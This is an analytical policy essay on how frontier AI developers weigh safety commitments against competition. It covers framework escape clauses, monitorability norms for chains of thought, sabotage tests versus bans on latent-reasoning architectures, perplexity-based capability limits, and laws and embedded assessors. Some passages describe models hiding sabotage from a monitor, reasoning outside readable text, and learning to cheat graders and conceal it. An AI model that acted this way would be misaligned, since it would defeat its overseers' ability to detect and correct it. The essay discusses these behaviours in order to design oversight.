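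They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Verification helps when it shows whether a rival has kept its safeguards, but information about how good the rival's model is may increase the danger if no agreement limits what either side does with it.

### Escape clauses in safety frameworks

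In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would even consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's reasoning was based on marginal risk, the danger its own model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking it in ChatGPT prevents less harm. Before lowering its requirements, however, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

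Critics doubted that these conditions would hold. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, saw the clause as a sign that competition, rather than safety, drives the company's decisions. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead to OpenAI dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models, but said he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

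In the payoff example, B's threat to drop its own safeguard stops A from cheating, so a clause like this could in principle discourage rivals from dropping theirs first. But the threat works because A would lose something if B carried it out. A rival that never agreed to any safeguard, or that expects OpenAI to follow it only slowly, has little reason to care. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, which is hard for an outsider to judge. It does not appear to have used the clause so far.

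Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy had committed the company to stop training more dangerous models if it didn't have adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest requirements into the second group. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models, and that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

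Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, told Time that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm.

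The condition about leadership makes some sense, because a company well ahead of its rivals loses few customers by waiting, as in the case where a lone adopter loses only 4. But Anthropic itself would decide whether it was in the lead, and a company that is only slightly ahead has the most to lose from delay. When both leading companies make their restraint depend on what others do, each can cite the other as its reason for continuing.

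Some of Anthropic's staff have not accepted this reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported much of what Coxon wrote but said he believed the company was trying its best. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on, which suggests that a company can bear at least a short sacrifice alone.

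### Norms that apply when all else is equal

If no company wants to go first, the obvious remedy is for several to move together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, tried this for readable reasoning on 27 January 2026. Its issue brief has the same title as the 2025 joint statement by researchers, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but goes further in recommending four norms:

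- Developers should create and publish tests of monitorability, then report the results in model cards "as appropriate".
- All else equal, they should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until methods for inspecting a model's internal numbers offer similar insight.
- They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

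The phrase "all else equal" greatly weakens the middle two norms. If a readable design and an unreadable one perform equally well, choosing the readable one involves no sacrifice. The two norms don't cover the harder case, where the unreadable design performs better. The fourth norm does cover it. In the Forum's example, a developer turns down an algorithm that would make its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. However, the Forum says only that developers "might" make this sacrifice.

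The brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. It gives a serious reason, which is that process supervision (training a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as the result) might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. But a company could also cite the exception for a less worthy reason, and the Forum named nobody to judge whether the exception applies.

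OpenAI's choice of architecture for GPT-6 Astra tested the norms about seven months later. Because the norms set no numerical threshold, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had broken them. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, suggested three kinds of reporting to address this.

The first is regular, independently verified figures for opaque serial depth, which measures how much reasoning a design allows without text. Redwood wants these to cover all of a company's internal general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees would also have a way to report false statements to it. Companies could publish each depth as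 a multiple of an openly available model's depth, which would have let outsiders interpret OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what test results would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much research compute and how many researchers a company devotes to the risky designs. That could reveal a change of direction well before a product appears.

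This would let competitors see whether they were all making the same choice, which makes an agreement possible in the payoff example. It would not oblige any company to choose a worse model. Redwood admits that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, so those with the most unusual designs would have the most reason to refuse.

### Banning a design or requiring a result

Safety researchers also disagree about what a binding rule should say. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is another name for latent reasoning), Hubinger proposed that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails a sabotage test. The model gets an ordinary task and a secret, harmful one, and tries to complete both while a monitor of similar ability watches. Researchers first try to bring out the model's full ability to deceive, because the test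 measures whether it could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to.

Hubinger argues that latent reasoning is bad mainly because it could help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of such designs usually reply that better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity will compensate. If so, Hubinger says, they should be able to demonstrate it. His rule would let the monitor use any such tools that the company uses in practice. A developer that failed the test could improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to watch. The companies might start with a joint statement or ask governments to legislate.

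A reply in the same discussion favours a rule against the architecture itself, because "it is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then many people have worked on the model and want to ship it. They can argue over whether the testers tried hard enough, or make a quick adjustment and declare the problem fixed. Sabotage tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for, whereas a readable chain of thought may reveal something nobody expected.

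A rule that looks cheaper in advance can be much harder to obey if its cost comes late. On a run that would otherwise cost $100 million in compute, a rule against looping would predictably add about $7 million to $22 million, by *SMELT*'s estimates. If a developer expects a 10% chance of failing the sabotage test and having to discard the run, Hubinger's rule has an expected cost of only $10 million. But a developer that does fail faces a loss of $100 million, just when it has a finished model to sell.

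Another contributor thought it would be easier to remove a harmful design once tests had shown the harm. The reply was that the evidence might come too late. A new architecture might make little difference to the first model that uses it but cause reasoning that models don't write out to improve faster in each later generation. By the time anyone noticed, the company's research might depend on the architecture.

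Under an architecture rule, a developer can calculate depth before paying for training, and one participant pointed out that unlimited depth has a precise mathematical definition. But such a rule would miss other causes of declining monitorability, such as RL that gives a model more control over what it writes. The person who defended the architecture rule suggested adopting the sabotage test as well, which seems better because the test would catch problems with other causes.

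OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad test result, which shows that a company will sometimes discard a finished model. But OpenAI soon had a successor ready, and a failure caused by the basic design could take much longer to correct.

### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's leaders proposed a more ambitious agreement, which would limit how capable models could become. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki asked rival companies to adopt common limits that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The companies would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims.

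Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence could be relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports their argument that rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. They said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though they don't appear to have given a figure.

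Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers calculate it from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it an 80% chance would have a perplexity of 1.25. Stanciuc gives OpenAI's score for GPT-3.5 as roughly 0.99 and puts the company's latest models below 0.8. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these are presumably values of the loss or a rescaled version of it.

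The measure has practical advantages for an agreement. It is a single number that a developer can track during pretraining, so the developer can stop before crossing a limit. An outside checker could recalculate it by running a saved copy of the model on text the developer had never seen.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published the company's own loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures. This is consistent with what he told Time in February, when he rejected restraint by one company alone, not restraint by all. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more RL.

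Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would not have distinguished between the two. Under such a limit, companies that could not improve pretraining would have a strong reason to put more effort into RL, the stage at which models learn to cheat graders and may learn to hide it.

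Kaplan's objection is weaker if the main goal is to keep models monitorable. Researchers have found that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing anything down. A limit on perplexity would restrain that ability directly, while still allowing gains like o3's, which came with a long chain of thought a monitor could read. It would not stop RL from teaching a model to control what it writes in its chain of thought, so developers would still need separate monitorability tests.

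In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded that a limit would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They thought a company might game it, since one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear further from the limit than it was. They still considered a numerical limit harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Pachocki had already acknowledged other difficulties, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the limit does not account for progress outside pretraining.

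A larger weakness is that the proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone. Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Until somebody settles these questions, OpenAI has given up nothing by making the offer. Exchanging loss curves may also carry the risk that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, because each company would learn more about how close its rival is without any limit on what either may do. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can raise antitrust questions as well, which a law would avoid.

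### What the law can require

OpenAI has asked for laws too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that OpenAI had supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and was now backing some bills it had previously declined to endorse. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, was sceptical, writing on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company could do both, since it may want a rule that binds its rivals but resist the version that would burden it most.

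Existing laws differ in whether they could force developers to accept worse performance for safety or oversight, or help confirm that they had. The table also includes outside assessors who work inside the companies.

| Measure | In effect | Can it require a sacrifice? | Can it verify one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Only where the developer's own published framework calls for one | To a limited extent, through incident reports and protected whistleblowers |
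| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mainly requires disclosure | To a limited extent, through incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Mainly requires disclosure | Yes, through annual independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, because the European Commission can restrict a model's sale | Yes, because the Commission can evaluate models itself |
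| Embedded assessors | Autumn 2026 | No | Yes, within the access and publication terms each company agrees |

American legislators have considered stronger rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A law of the modest kind requires leading companies to give up little, but it can prevent less careful competitors from falling below those practices and make it harder for any company to abandon them quietly.

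SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a promise to pause could become enforceable if a company includes it. But the company chooses what to include and can revise the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework for SB 53, but it slowed Astra under a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. When it released the new document in May, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. OpenAI has proposed building a national law on the three state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Such a law could have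 the same gap.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art. Depending on how regulators count operations, the reporting rules for individual models may not cover some of the strongest ones.

A first violation of the RAISE Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for the same company. In the payoff example, a fine of that size would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating only from 33% to 32%. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market is the greater threat, because exclusion would take away the extra sales that make cheating worthwhile.

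Under the EU Act, developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the most serious risks, which could mean accepting a weaker product. The developer makes the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months and has not yet used them to make a company withhold or weaken a leading model.

### Assessors inside the companies

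Outside evaluators have gained much better access in 2026, though companies still control some of what evaluators publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and approved which private information it could disclose. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's entire post about the evaluation.

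Later arrangements gave evaluators more independence. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors could find out things that outsiders cannot, such as whether OpenAI trained a deeper version of Astra and rejected it, or when it had planned to start the training run it put on hold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. Regular figures of that kind from OpenAI would have shown within months that Superalignment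 was getting less than the 20% of compute it was promised.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result, shows how much a company can still withhold. The evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a list of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

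Redactions need not prevent an agreement between rivals. A competitor can learn that the company has stayed within an agreed limit without seeing a secret design, provided it trusts the assessor who checked. Delays are a more serious problem because, in the payoff example, B has to discover a breach before it loses its customers. A report that appears months after a model's release would come too late for B to respond.
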